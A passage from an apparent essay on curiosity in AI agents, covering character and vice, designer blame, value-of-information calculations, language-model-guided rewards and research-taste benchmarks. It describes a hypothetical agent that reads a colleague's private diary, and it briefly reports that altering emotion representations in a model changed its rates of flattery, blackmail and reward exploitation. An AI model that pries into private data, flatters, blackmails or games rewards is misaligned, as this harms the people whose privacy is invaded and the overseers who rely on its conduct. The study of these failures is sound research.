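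Contextual integrity deals best with social context. It explains what Manson's character Tony did wrong in the restaurant, where his question about the trial gave everyone at the table information about his friend. But it doesn't explain what he did wrong at the funeral, because his question about the figurine gave away no private information. Tony was unkind there, and an agent would need some way to recognise unkindness to avoid doing the same.

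Contextual integrity and epistemic restraint can give different verdicts because contextual integrity judges the flow of information and epistemic restraint judges the person seeking it. A neighbour who gossips to Tom about Jerry's cancer breaks a norm, though Tom does nothing wrong. If Tom tries and fails to read Jerry's emails, no information flows and so no norm is broken, but Manson still blames him. A designer who wants to prevent prying therefore has to penalise the attempt as well as the observation. An agent that merely gets no reward for failed attempts might learn to pry more skilfully, or to go wherever prying is easiest.

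Even a perfect restraint only keeps the agent away from certain things. With a limit of zero on the diary, the office program would reach the basement valve sooner, but only because it had less to read, and it would still finish the staff directory before getting there.

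## Can an agent driven by a bonus be virtuous or vicious?

If a person read a colleague's diary because every entry was new to them, we would call them a snoop. The office program did the same thing, but philosophers disagree about whether the word fits it. Some think such words describe character, and that the program has none. Others would apply them to any lasting tendency that does harm. Still others would criticize only whoever chose the bonus.

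### The case that the program has no character

For Ross, virtuous curiosity is partly a person's own achievement and rests on an appreciation of knowledge that a curious fieldmouse lacks. The office program seems even further from virtuous curiosity than the mouse. It learned to open files by training on a number that somebody else chose, and neither a count nor a prediction error amounts to caring about knowledge. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard denies that current AI models are curious at all, because she takes curiosity to be a motivation to pursue goods such as knowledge.

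Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets out what a system would need to have a character. Zare accepts that language models have emotions in a limited, functional sense. When Sofroniew and colleagues altered the internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, they changed how often it flattered users, resorted to blackmail or exploited flaws in its reward. But Zare argues that such states belong to an agent only if the system also has something like a body to regulate, so that things can go well or badly for it. It must also have a continuous history and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. The office program has none of these, and it loses nothing if it never reads the diary. Zare doesn't claim to have proved that no other design could have a character.

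By the same reasoning, the program would not be vicious either. Presumably only something that could have wanted knowledge is at fault for not wanting it. Some philosophers hold that a mere lack of desire for knowledge is enough for an intellectual vice, as Kotsonis explains, but taken literally, this would attribute the vice of incuriosity even to objects such as bricks.

The point about training is the weakest part of this case. People acquire virtues and vices largely by imitation and habit, and parents use praise and punishment to form habits in children too young to choose them. If a history of rewards ruled out character, few people would have a character. But adults can examine their habits and try to change them. Ross says a virtue depends only loosely on such efforts, but a program that can make none fails to meet even a loose requirement. This difference is less clear for a language-model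 agent, which can at least criticize its own conduct in words.

### The case for judging what it does

Crerar (2018), in *Bad Judgement*, notes that accounts of intellectual vice have tended to rely on either bad motives or bad effects. In a program, effects are much easier to find than motives.

Ohlhorst's *Virtues for AI* defines virtues broadly as excellent dispositions, so even a knife's sharpness counts, because it makes the knife cut well. Ohlhorst thinks the virtues of current AI systems are more like those of a knife than those of a knight, because they serve narrow purposes and the systems can't develop them on their own. Ohlhorst also argues that machine-learning models cannot plan or investigate. That claim is out of date, since systems such as AutoDiscovery now propose and test hypotheses, but the argument for knife-like virtues doesn't depend on it.

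In the philosopher Ernest Sosa's theory, curiosity is an auxiliary competence. It puts people in a position to acquire true beliefs, for instance by leading someone to climb a mountain and see from a new perspective, but it doesn't produce those beliefs directly. Ohlhorst suggests that a plug-in that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia gave it a similar habit without requiring agency. A novelty bonus that teaches an agent to leave the first room of a maze seems an even better example of such a habit.

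Faults can be treated the same way. Kotsonis counts a trait as an epistemic vice if it systematically causes epistemic harm, whatever the motive. A program that opens private files whenever it can is doing what John did with his neighbours' letters. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, similarly say that AI agents should behave in epistemically virtuous ways. They argue that the agents' impact matters for ethics and safety, whether or not the agents can form justified beliefs. Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, argues that on this view of virtue, algorithms can probably exceed people in unbiased perception, though people will probably remain ahead in intellectual autonomy.

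In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) build virtue profiles of language models by having them rank five responses to each of seven dilemmas. They compare these rankings with reference orderings, which run from the response that best expresses a virtue such as courage or temperance to the one that expresses it least. They kept only the orderings that at least 95% of more than 100 respondents confirmed. Curiosity is not among their five virtues, and a model that ranks a discreet answer first might still read someone's diary when it acts.

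Judging by results also has a problem, because the verdict depends on which results one counts. After the office program has read the directory and the diary, it has 2,000 true beliefs. If a good inquirer is one who reliably gets true beliefs, the program is an excellent inquirer, and half of its success comes from reading the diary. To call it defective, one has to count harm, as Kotsonis does, or significance, which nobody has yet managed to measure.

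Whether a trait is a virtue or a vice also depends on the setting. The philosopher Julia Driver's theory judges traits by their usual effects, so kindness would be a vice in a world where it mostly did harm. Likewise, the bonus that taught an agent to play *Breakout* well could produce a virtue in the game and a vice in an office. This dependence on setting isn't absurd, but it means we can't condemn novelty-seeking in general.

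Even theories that define virtue and vice by their effects may require a mind. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* quotes Driver's definition of a moral virtue as a disposition to produce "intentional action that is systematically productive of the good". Quassim Cassam, whose theory Kotsonis extends, calls vices blameworthy or otherwise reprehensible, and Kotsonis keeps the condition that a vice reflects badly on its owner. The diary reflects badly on the program in the sense that people have a reason not to trust it, but not in the sense that the program ought to be ashamed. *The Polite Liar* (2025) openly accepts the weaker sense and applies virtue concepts to machines only as "functional dispositions in output".

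### The case against the designer

The same paper argues that language models make confident claims without regard for truth because the reward used to train them leaves truth out, and it proposes adding a term for evidence. Similarly, one could say that the office program reads the diary because its bonus leaves out consent, and that the person who chose the bonus is responsible for the omission. *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* likewise argues that robots that help care for patients can't answer for what they do, so responsibility stays with caregivers, designers and institutions. IACE's *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* suggests the phrase "virtue-by-proxy" for systems that stand in for the virtue of their programmers, and there could presumably be vice by proxy too.

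The designer's vice, however, would be something like carelessness rather than curiosity, since they may have no interest in the diary. Pathak and colleagues tested their prediction-error bonus on *Super Mario Bros.*, where no one's privacy was at stake. Someone who runs the same code on a network full of email bears more responsibility. In a large organisation, one team might choose the reward and another might grant the access, each reasonably assuming that the other had thought about privacy. The program would still be reading diaries, but it could be hard to find anyone involved with a bad character.

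We can therefore blame the designer and still describe the program's tendency. When a dog bites a postman, we blame the owner who left the gate open, and we also say that the dog tends to bite. The remaining dispute is whether calling the program's tendency a vice adds anything to calling it a defect.

### Ross's conditions, one at a time

Suppose we set that dispute aside and ask how an agent with a bonus would do by Ross's standards.

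The office program fails the test of discernment because its bonus is the same for the directory and the diary. Ross's history student, who learns the dates of great events but never wonders about their causes, would do well under such a bonus because dates are plentiful and easy to collect. The formula causes this failure, and a bonus that rose with significance would correct it if somebody could measure significance.

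Whether the agent is exacting depends on which bonus the designer uses. A count bonus encourages it to give up early, while a bonus for surprise can keep it at the lobby display forever, like Ross's would-be builder of a perpetual motion machine. Information gain does better, but it still favours easy questions over hard ones. Suppose the valve is leaking for one of two equally likely reasons, and it takes ten tests to find out which. The answer yields one bit, but in the same ten ticks the program could read ten directory entries and gain 40 bits, so it will put off the valve until it runs out of easy reading. A designer could improve on this by rewarding the answer to a whole question according to its importance, instead of adding up the bits.

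The program has the same trouble with timeliness as Ross's academic, whose interest in novel ideas keeps them from finishing anything. If it is already 90% sure of a conclusion, a test that settles the matter yields 0.47 bits on average. Answering a new question with 16 equally likely answers yields 4 bits, so the bonus favours starting new inquiries rather than finishing old ones. Shrinking the bonus's weight during training doesn't solve this, because the schedule doesn't depend on whether the agent is in the middle of something. Lowering the weight while the agent was engaged in a worthwhile inquiry would help, as long as the agent could still respond to something urgent, such as a fire alarm.

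An agent driven by a bonus is not motivated by a love of knowledge for its own sake. The name "intrinsic reward" suggests that it is, but the name only describes where the reward comes from. When the bonus is meant to help with a task, knowledge is a means to an end, as it is for the geologist who wants a job with an oil company. An agent trained on the bonus alone has no other task, but it learns to do whatever earns the bonus, which may not involve learning anything about the world.

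Ross's ordinary tests of motive don't work well here. An agent might keep opening unfamiliar files after the designer switched off the bonus, but that could be habit. A language model asked why it cared could easily answer, like the hiker Hamish, that it likes to learn about nature, because it has read many people saying so.

Ross doesn't ask for much reflection, though. He borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between helping people because it is right and helping them because they are suffering. Hamish's motive is like the second, since he responds directly to what makes geology worth studying. An agent whose bonus depended on how much an observation explained would be drawn to the same features. But being drawn to them can't be enough for appreciation, or a search engine that listed the most explanatory pages first would have it too. A better formula can change what an agent seeks,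 but it can't determine whether the agent values what it finds.

### An earlier list of what is missing

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) asks what agents driven by a bonus lack, without using the language of virtue. It focuses on specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information. In one example, a reader of a mystery story comes across a splash of dark fluid on a white wall and wants to know how it got there. She knows what she is looking for, so she can turn the page or ask someone who has read the book. Her curiosity ends when she learns that two clergymen threw soup at the wall.

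This kind of curiosity directs people towards a missing answer and stops when they find it or something distracts them. People seek out this curiosity, as when the reader goes back to the bookshop for another mystery. Over the years it tends to build on what they already know.

Agents with novelty bonuses mostly lack these five properties. They get the bonus only after seeing something, when it is no longer new, so training draws them back to places that were rewarding instead of towards an answer. Ady and colleagues say such methods are "not so choosy" about novelty. They built a simple agent with three of the five properties and put it in a small grid world. It went directly to its targets and learned to return to the places that made it curious. The researchers wrote by hand the rules it used to recognise a gap in its knowledge.

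An agent with all five properties would have a question, and so something to be exacting about, but it need not be discerning. Tom's curiosity about what is wrong with his neighbour Jerry isn't discerning, although his question is very specific. Ady and colleagues illustrate distraction with a shopper who is intensely curious about a film star's family troubles until it is time to pay. Losing interest this way isn't the same as being timely, because the distraction may matter less than the question.

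Building on earlier interests could even make matters worse. Ady and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people watched a Target gift card emerge gradually from an envelope and others saw it all at once. Those who had to wait to learn which shop it was for ended up with a better opinion of Target. Ady and colleagues suggest that satisfying curiosity may generally make people value its subject more. If so, a learner that starts with gossip will come to care more about gossip.

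### What depends on the answer

If the program has no character, the colleague has no reason to resent it, and an apology from it would be meaningless. The complaint should go to the people who ran it. If the program does have a character, blame and forgiveness might make sense. Either way, the colleague has lost some privacy, and someone needs to change the reward or lock the diary away.

Gibea and Uszkai (2026) take a similarly practical approach to self-driving cars in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*. They want cars to have a "functional" version of *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, so that the cars can use experience to make decisions that suit the context. For example, a car can learn to respond properly when a human driver flashes their headlights to let it merge, without appreciating the courtesy.

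The question of motive does leave designers with one practical worry, which is that good behaviour may depend on circumstances. Clement, the scientist who wants acclaim, asks good questions only as long as they bring him recognition. Likewise, an agent might leave diaries alone only in the situations its training covered. Zare argues that approved outputs are not enough to show that a system is aligned with human values, and that its dispositions must also stay stable in new situations and when incentives change. A designer can test for this stability without deciding whether the agent has a character, for example by copying an invented diary into an unlabelled folder and checking whether the agent stops reading once it sees what the file is.

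## Can significance be calculated from what information is used for?

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers the measure of importance that novelty bonuses lack, at least for questions that bear on a choice. An answer is worth as much as it improves the choice, on average:

value of information = expected payoff of the best choice after observing − expected payoff of the best choice now

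Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, described the value of information in 1966. It is measured in the same units as the payoffs, such as money, so two answers that carry the same number of bits can have very different values.

### What the valve test is worth

The valve in the office basement has a 10% chance of leaking. Suppose a repair costs 10 and an unrepaired leak does 200 worth of damage. Without a test, leaving the valve alone costs 20 on average and repairing it costs 10, so the program should order the repair. With a perfect test, it would order the repair only if the valve was leaking, which costs 1 on average. The test is therefore worth 9.

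The lobby display, the staff directory and the colleague's diary have no value for this decision, because the program's best choice is to order the repair for 10 whatever it reads there. Information gain and surprise both ranked the directory and the diary far above the test, but the value of information ranks the test first.

The measure also depends on the stakes, which information gain ignored. Suppose the chance of a leak is only 1 in 1,000. If a water leak costs 200, the program's best choice without a test is to leave the valve alone, at an average cost of 0.20. The test reduces that cost to 0.01, so it is worth 0.19. If a gas leak costs a million, the program would pay 10 for the repair without a test, so the test is worth 9.99. With a water leak, if the repair cost 250, more than the damage, nobody would order it. The test would then be worth nothing, although it would provide just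 as much information about the valve.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative expected value. Skyrms explains the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Without the test, the program must pick one action to cover both results, but with it the program can pick a different action for each result, or the same one if the result makes no difference. So the informed choice is at least as good on average, and strictly better if some result would change what the program does. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the proof in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in an article Hosiasson published in 1931.

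The theorem has conditions, and curious agents can violate them. One is that making the observation changes nothing else that matters. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Reading someone's diary may also teach the reader something, but it invades the owner's privacy. Another condition is that the agent will draw the right conclusions and act on them, and a language model misled by a bad document doesn't meet it.

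The diary has no value for the decision about the valve, but it can have value for other decisions. Suppose the program also arranges staffing. Booking a substitute for the colleague costs 5, being short-staffed costs 200, and there is a 1% chance that the colleague is ill and will be away. Without more information, the program would book nobody, at an average cost of 2. If the diary would show whether the colleague will be away, reading it would reduce the average cost to 0.05, so the diary is worth 1.95. A novelty bonus made the program indifferent between public and private information, but the value of information can make it prefer the diary unless the payoffs include the colleague's loss from having it read.

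### Algorithms that build it in

In principle, an agent could compute the best plan for both learning and acting, and that plan would have it seek exactly the information worth having. Such a plan usually takes far too much computation to find, so researchers look for simpler rules. They often test these on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. An agent's regret is how much less reward it gets than if it had always chosen the best action.

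An agent could calculate the value of its next observation alone. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) shows how this can fail. Suppose one action is known to give a reward of 1 half the time. Another gives a reward of 1 either three-quarters of the time or a quarter of the time, and the agent assigns a one in five chance to the better case. A single success would raise that probability to only about 43%, so the agent would still prefer the familiar action. Because one trial can't change its choice, the agent calculates that the trial has no value. It therefore never tries the second action, and over 1,000 rounds it loses 50 in reward on average. Two successes in a row would change its choice, but the calculation includes only the next observation.

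Russo and Van Roy propose measuring progress towards the right choice in bits. At each step, their agent chooses the action, or the random mixture of actions, with the smallest

information ratio = (expected regret)² / information gained about which action is best

The numerator is the square of what the agent expects to lose by not choosing the best action this time. The denominator includes only the bits that help identify that action. An agent using this rule will accept a loss now if it learns enough about what to do later. For example, one of many actions might give a reward of 1 and the rest nothing, while an extra action gives at most half that reward but reveals which action gives 1. Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, never uses the extra action because it is never the best, so it tries the others one at a time.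 Russo and Van Roy's agent uses the extra action once and then always chooses the best one.

Another of their examples shows what goes wrong if the denominator counts every bit. A shop can offer a customer any selection of its products, and the customer takes the one they like most. Offering everything is always best, so the shop doesn't need to learn the customer's tastes. But an algorithm with a bonus for any information about those tastes will, if there are enough products, withhold the favourite to find out what the customer would choose instead. The customer then gets at most half as much from the visit. The office program did something similar when it read the directory instead of testing the valve.

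In 2,000 simulated runs with ten actions and 1,000 rounds, information-directed sampling had an average regret of 18.0, compared with 28.1 for Thompson sampling. A rule given the number of rounds in advance did nearly as well, with 18.4. On another problem, that rule beat a simplified version of information-directed sampling, with a regret of 50.3 compared with 58.4.

Bits about the best action can still be a poor guide when the best action is hardly better than the others. Suppose the program must choose one of 16 plumbers, one of whom is slightly better than the rest. Identifying that plumber takes 4 bits, however little it matters. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent aim for an action that is merely good enough. In each round the agent computes a target action that minimizes

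loss = bits needed to identify the target + β × expected (shortfall in reward)²

The shortfall is how much less the target action earns than the best one, and β is the weight the designer gives it. Suppose the 15 ordinary plumbers each cost 1 more than the best one, and β is 1. Finding the best plumber has a loss of 4, while choosing one at random has a loss of about 0.94, so of those two options the agent should choose at random. If each ordinary plumber cost 10 more, choosing at random would have a loss of about 94, and finding the best one would be well worth 4 bits. This comes closer to a term for significance than any of the novelty bonuses, because the same 4 bits can be worth getting in one case and not in the other.

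At a very large β, the method becomes Thompson sampling, and at a β near zero the agent chooses almost at random. Arumugam and Van Roy found intermediate values of β at which the agent reached the best action faster than Thompson sampling did, in simulated problems with up to 250 actions.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) then combined the two ideas in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*. They warn that an agent can be remarkably efficient at "seeking immaterial information" and still be of little use. Their method measures information about the target action instead of the best one. It performed slightly better than information-directed sampling on one test problem and no better on the other. Both problems were bandits, in which an action has no effect on later situations. In most reinforcement learning, the agent would need a whole target policy, and Arumugam and Van Roy left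 computing one to future work.

The closest recent work on language models uses search rewards, in Hu and colleagues' 2026 paper and in *CIGPO*. These rewards avoid that difficulty because the only decision is which answer to give.

### What the calculation leaves out

Each of these methods needs a task reward that already measures what matters. The test was worth 9 because the designer knew to enter a loss of 200 for a leak. If the designer had entered 50, leaving the valve alone would have been the best choice without a test, and the test would have been worth 4. If the designer had forgotten about leaks, the test would have been worth nothing, because the calculation includes only consequences that appear in the payoffs.

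The agent also needs some idea of which things in the world might affect others. If Oudeyer's robot had assigned zero probability to joysticks moving cranes, no calculation would have led it to try the joystick.

A different objection is that some answers matter even though they change no decision. Hamish, Ross's hiker, wants to know whether Ben Nevis is growing or shrinking, but the answer will not change what he does. By this measure, it is worth as much to him as the number of grains in a patch of desert. The family of a sailor lost at sea may badly want to know how he died, even years after they could have done anything about it, and it would be strange to tell them that the question has no significance.

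A defender can include knowledge itself in the payoffs, so that the family is better off for knowing. That gives the right result, but only because the designer has entered by hand how much the answer matters. Skyrms begins his essay by allowing that knowledge may be an end in itself, then turns to its use in decisions, which is all that Good's theorem covers.

We also can't calculate what research is worth from the decisions it informs when nobody knows its uses. Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made this point in his 1939 essay "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge". He recalled asking the industrialist George Eastman who had done the most useful scientific work in the world. When Eastman named Marconi, for the radio, Flexner replied that Marconi's share was almost negligible. He credited James Clerk Maxwell, who had worked out the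 theory of electromagnetic waves, and Heinrich Hertz, who had detected them. Neither had been interested in practical uses. In the 1870s, a list of decisions that Maxwell's equations might affect would not have included whether to equip a ship with a radio.

A decision theorist could answer that a sensible list has an entry for uses nobody has thought of yet, but it is hard to give that entry a number. The number would have to be larger for Maxwell's equations than for the staff directory, most plausibly because a law of nature bears on a vast range of situations, while a directory entry concerns only one person's desk. That is a judgement about how much an answer explains, which is close to what Grimm and Treanor were trying to capture.

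Flexner's examples also come from research that succeeded. Many people in the 1870s were pursuing questions that never led to anything, and he didn't say how many. He didn't claim that all research turns out to be useful, and he thought usefulness wasn't its real justification. His essay gives a good reason to distrust a low estimate of basic science's value, but it doesn't show that an agent should explore whatever is new. Schmitt and Lahroodi's case for undirected curiosity, which can draw people into subjects they had no prior reason to care about, doesn't show this either.

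Even with the right payoffs, the value of information can be hard to compute, because the agent has to work out what it would do after each possible result, and then what it would observe and do after that. Russo and Van Roy note that one improved version of the one-step rule, when implemented directly, needs about T³ basic operations per decision in a problem of T rounds, or roughly a billion when T is 1,000. Information-directed sampling needs less computation, but it still has to calculate how every action would change the agent's beliefs. For complicated problems, Russo and Van Roy estimate these changes from a sample of the ways the world might be.

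### Averaging over future decisions

Several of these objections concern decisions that nobody has listed. One reply is to average over many decisions the agent might someday face instead of listing them individually. A person who learns some chemistry or geography usually has no particular choice in mind, but expects the knowledge to be useful somewhere.

The valve shows what this does. Let a fault that nobody repairs cost 1, and let the repair cost t, which lies between 0 and 1. If the chance of a fault is p, an agent with no test pays either t or p on average, whichever is smaller. An agent with a perfect test pays p × t. So

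value of the test = min(t, p) − p × t

In the original example, a repair costs 10 and the damage is 200, so t is 0.05. With p at 0.1, multiplying the result by 200 gives 9 again.

If the agent doesn't know what repairs will cost and treats every t between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the average value of the test is p(1 − p)/2, which depends only on p. Any yes-or-no question with even odds is therefore worth 0.125, whether it is about a gas leak or about whether a wall has an even number of bricks.

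If the agent weights decisions in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which favors those where the repair is either very cheap or almost as expensive as the damage, the weighted total equals the expected information gain, apart from a constant that depends on the choice of units. For the valve, it is 0.47 bits. Information gain can therefore be understood as the value of information for a particular range of decisions, applied identically to every question. Because the range is the same for every question, the directory and the diary return to the top of the list.

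Economists and philosophers have studied this connection in general. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem, and work out which measures qualify. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2012), in *The Appeal of Information Transactions*, derived an index of how attractive it is to buy a piece of information at a given price. The index depends on the relative entropy between the buyer's beliefs before and after, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Houthooft and colleagues used as a novelty bonus.

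The result depends on which decisions go into the average. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein uses a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish to argue that a practical person should choose how to score the accuracy of her beliefs based on the decisions she expects to face. Someone who mostly decides whether to evacuate buildings should care a lot about the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of fire, while someone who bets on coin tosses with friends can ignore errors of that size.

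Viteri and colleagues don't specify which decisions the information is for. Suppose one agent's log can be used to reproduce another's with a small error, whatever the world is like. Then, for any choice among finitely many options with payoffs between 0 and 1, someone who relies on the first log instead of the second loses at most that error on average. An agent that inspects the alarm machine can therefore decide at least as well as one that plays with the display, whatever the decision. But the test can't rank a log of the directory against a log of the valve test, because each would be more useful for some decisions. Ranking them requires a view about which decisions are likely. Viteri and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can calculate their numerical score to any desired accuracy for every policy a computer could follow.

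Significance disappears from the average because every question gets the same range of decisions. A designer can put it back by giving each question its own range. The question about the valve would come with frequent decisions in which mistakes do serious harm, and the question about the number of bricks in the wall would come with almost no such decisions. These ranges would also reflect that some information can wait. If somebody may one day ask for a colleague's room number, the program can look it up then, so memorizing the directory now is worth very little. Checking for a leak is more urgent, because a leak may do its damage before anyone thinks to look.

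Answering the two objections requires opposite choices about the range of uses. The range has to be wide to do justice to research like Maxwell's, and it has to include uses that nobody can describe. The less the designer knows about those uses, the less reason there is to give different questions different ranges, and the closer the result comes to information gain. The range has to be narrow to make the program test the valve, and someone must supply the probabilities and costs. A plumber could do that for valves, having seen which faults occur and what they cost.

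## Can a system learn from people which questions matter?

A curious agent would need an expert like the plumber for every subject it might look into. People have already written down much of what experts know, in repair manuals, textbooks, complaints and reviews, and language models train on this writing. A designer could therefore ask a language model which tasks or observations matter and reward the agent accordingly. If that isn't enough, people can rate some examples, and a model can learn to predict their ratings.

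In the office, nobody would have to enter a loss of 200 for a leak if the program could query a recent language model about what matters more. The model would almost certainly rank a leaking valve above a new code on the lobby display. It would also rank a gas leak above a water leak, although the two tests provide the same number of bits.

### Three methods from 2023

The method in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), called ELLM, pays an agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests. It describes the agent's surroundings in words and asks the model what the agent might do there. If there is a tree nearby, the model might suggest chopping it down. The method drops goals the agent has already achieved. After each action, it compares a description of what happened with the remaining goals:

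reward = similarity to the closest goal, if this is above a threshold; otherwise 0

The researchers tested ELLM in Crafter, a survival game, and in a simulated house that a robot has to tidy. They compared it with other intrinsic rewards, including one from Burda and colleagues, and with an agent that received the true task rewards. ELLM agents tried more of the things a sensible person would try, and they usually learned specific tasks later at least as well as agents with other intrinsic rewards.

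This partly answers Oudeyer's argument for rewards that ignore the task. His robot couldn't know that the joystick would help it reach the ball, but a language model might have suggested pushing it, because people write about using joysticks to move things. The model would have been less likely to suggest something nobody had written about.

*OMNI* (2023) addresses a weakness of learning progress, which favours whatever the agent is getting better at. An agent can get better at endlessly many tasks, most of them slight variations on what it can already do. OMNI therefore chooses practice tasks by combining learning progress with a language model's judgement of which tasks would be interesting, given what the agent already does well. Tasks the model judges boring get almost no practice.

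Suppose an agent can reliably collect one piece of wood. Its success rate at collecting two pieces has risen from 40% to 60%, and its success rate at making a pickaxe from 5% to 10%. Choosing tasks by learning progress alone would favour collecting two pieces, then three, then four. A model trained on text about how people play such games would probably choose the pickaxe. In the experiments, agents learned more with OMNI than when they practised tasks at random or chose them by learning progress alone.

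The researchers don't define interest, which they say is hard to define, let alone measure. They rely on the model having learned it from human writing. Philosophers who tried to define a worthwhile question never agreed on a rule, and a system that imitates people's judgments doesn't need one. But human writing is mainly evidence of what people are interested in, which can differ from what is interesting, and the system's judgments will reflect that difference.

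*Motif* (2023) turns a language model's preferences into a reward. Its agent plays *NetHack*, a difficult dungeon exploration game that reports events in short messages. The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Meta's Llama 2 70B and asked which was better for the player. The model preferred a message about a staircase to "It's solid stone", because a staircase might lead to progress. It had no preference between "It's solid stone" and an empty message.

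A smaller network then learned to give each message a score, r, that fits these choices:

probability that the model prefers a to b = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If one message scores 2 points more than another, the large model should prefer it 88% of the time. The agent receives the score of each message it sees as a reward, which shrinks when a message keeps coming back. The large model finishes its work before the agent starts to play, which saves computation. An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained directly on the game score, and combining the two rewards did better still.

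The language model used as the judge needs accurate information about the subject. When the researchers asked another language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, about *NetHack*, its output described the game as a first-person shooter. But designers can at least check what such a reward encourages. The researchers calculated the reward for a held-out set of messages and read the highest-scoring ones. The same check on a novelty bonus would only show which messages were unfamiliar.

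### From games to research

OMNI picks from a list of tasks, which limits what the agent can find interesting. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model invent new tasks and write the code for the worlds where the agent attempts them. The model can't consider every earlier task at once, so it starts from a small batch of related ones. After it writes a new task, the system finds the most similar tasks in its archive and asks a model whether the new one is still interesting, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. The researchers compare this to scholars who work from part of the literature and then check the rest before publishing. They also note that judging a solution is often easier for models than producing one.

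Other designers use a language model only to translate a person's instructions. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Yu and colleagues in which a person tells a robot what to do, or corrects it, and the model converts the words into a reward function. The person still decides what matters, so this method is safer than OMNI-EPIC, but it can't help when nobody knows what to ask for.

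AI systems now also choose scientific projects, which have no score like the one in *NetHack*. In an early study, Agarwal and colleagues rewarded their system, AutoDiscovery, for hypotheses that a language model rated as interesting, but people found the results scarcely more interesting than those from a reward for changes in belief. Researchers have since begun to test models' judgement of research directly, often calling it "taste".

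### How well do models judge significance now?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

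To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared these verdicts with the scores of researchers from the opposite discussion pair, which agreed with them 77% of the time. The models agreed with the verdicts between 41% and 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model clearly above chance, though only narrowly. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score can be off by about ten points either way, so the test is too imprecise to rank the weaker models. The results do suggest that skill at other kinds of work doesn't guarantee good judgement of research.

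Fable 5 agreed with the researchers less often when both proposals answered the same question. It agreed with them on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, but on only 60% of all pairs, so it must have agreed on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs. Baig and colleagues found that models tended to favour the proposal that better answered the question, although the instructions told them not to concentrate on this. Removing the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points across the models. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

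Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* let researchers discuss and change their verdicts but didn't let models do the same. One reader estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and pointed out that the models had no web search, so neither side had much chance to form a considered opinion. An author agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. He didn't think a staged discussion would help models much, because they can already use more time to reason. With more reasoning, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60%, but the other models didn't improve consistently.

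Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (2026) measures whether they can design informative experiments on a set problem. It recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant area and paid them to read the literature for between four and 16 hours. At least two of them attempted each task with the same computing budget, and the best human attempt served as the baseline. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses in which the best AI systems beat a human expert baseline on this kind of "experimental research taste".

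Hall and Myers also tested how well models choose questions in political science, by comparing them with the published work of a leading scholar. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. The same pattern appears in mathematics, where AI systems have recently settled unsolved problems that mathematicians had already decided were important.

Models come closer to people on the less demanding judgement of whether a problem is interesting. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared models' ratings of mathematics problems with those of paid volunteers and of competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but they mostly failed to reproduce the distribution of people's ratings. The study also asked about 11 possible reasons for finding a problem interesting, and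 models' reasons matched people's only weakly. A model could therefore agree with people that a problem is interesting because of a feature they don't care about, and then disagree with them about other problems.

### Popularity as a stand-in

Collecting expert judgements is expensive, so many researchers use signs of popularity instead. *TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which other papers cite them:

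V = change in citations / change in time

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) combines seven measures drawn from publication records into a single index, which it applies to physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. It presents the index, which needs no experts, as a decent measure of how much a paper helped its field and as groundwork for AI systems that will decide which scientific ideas to pursue.

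Citations carry some information, since people seldom cite work they have no use for. But they come faster in large, crowded fields, and they reflect what other researchers were already working on. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. His citation velocity for those 34 years would have been close to zero, so a system that learned from citations in 1880 would have directed its agents to other questions.

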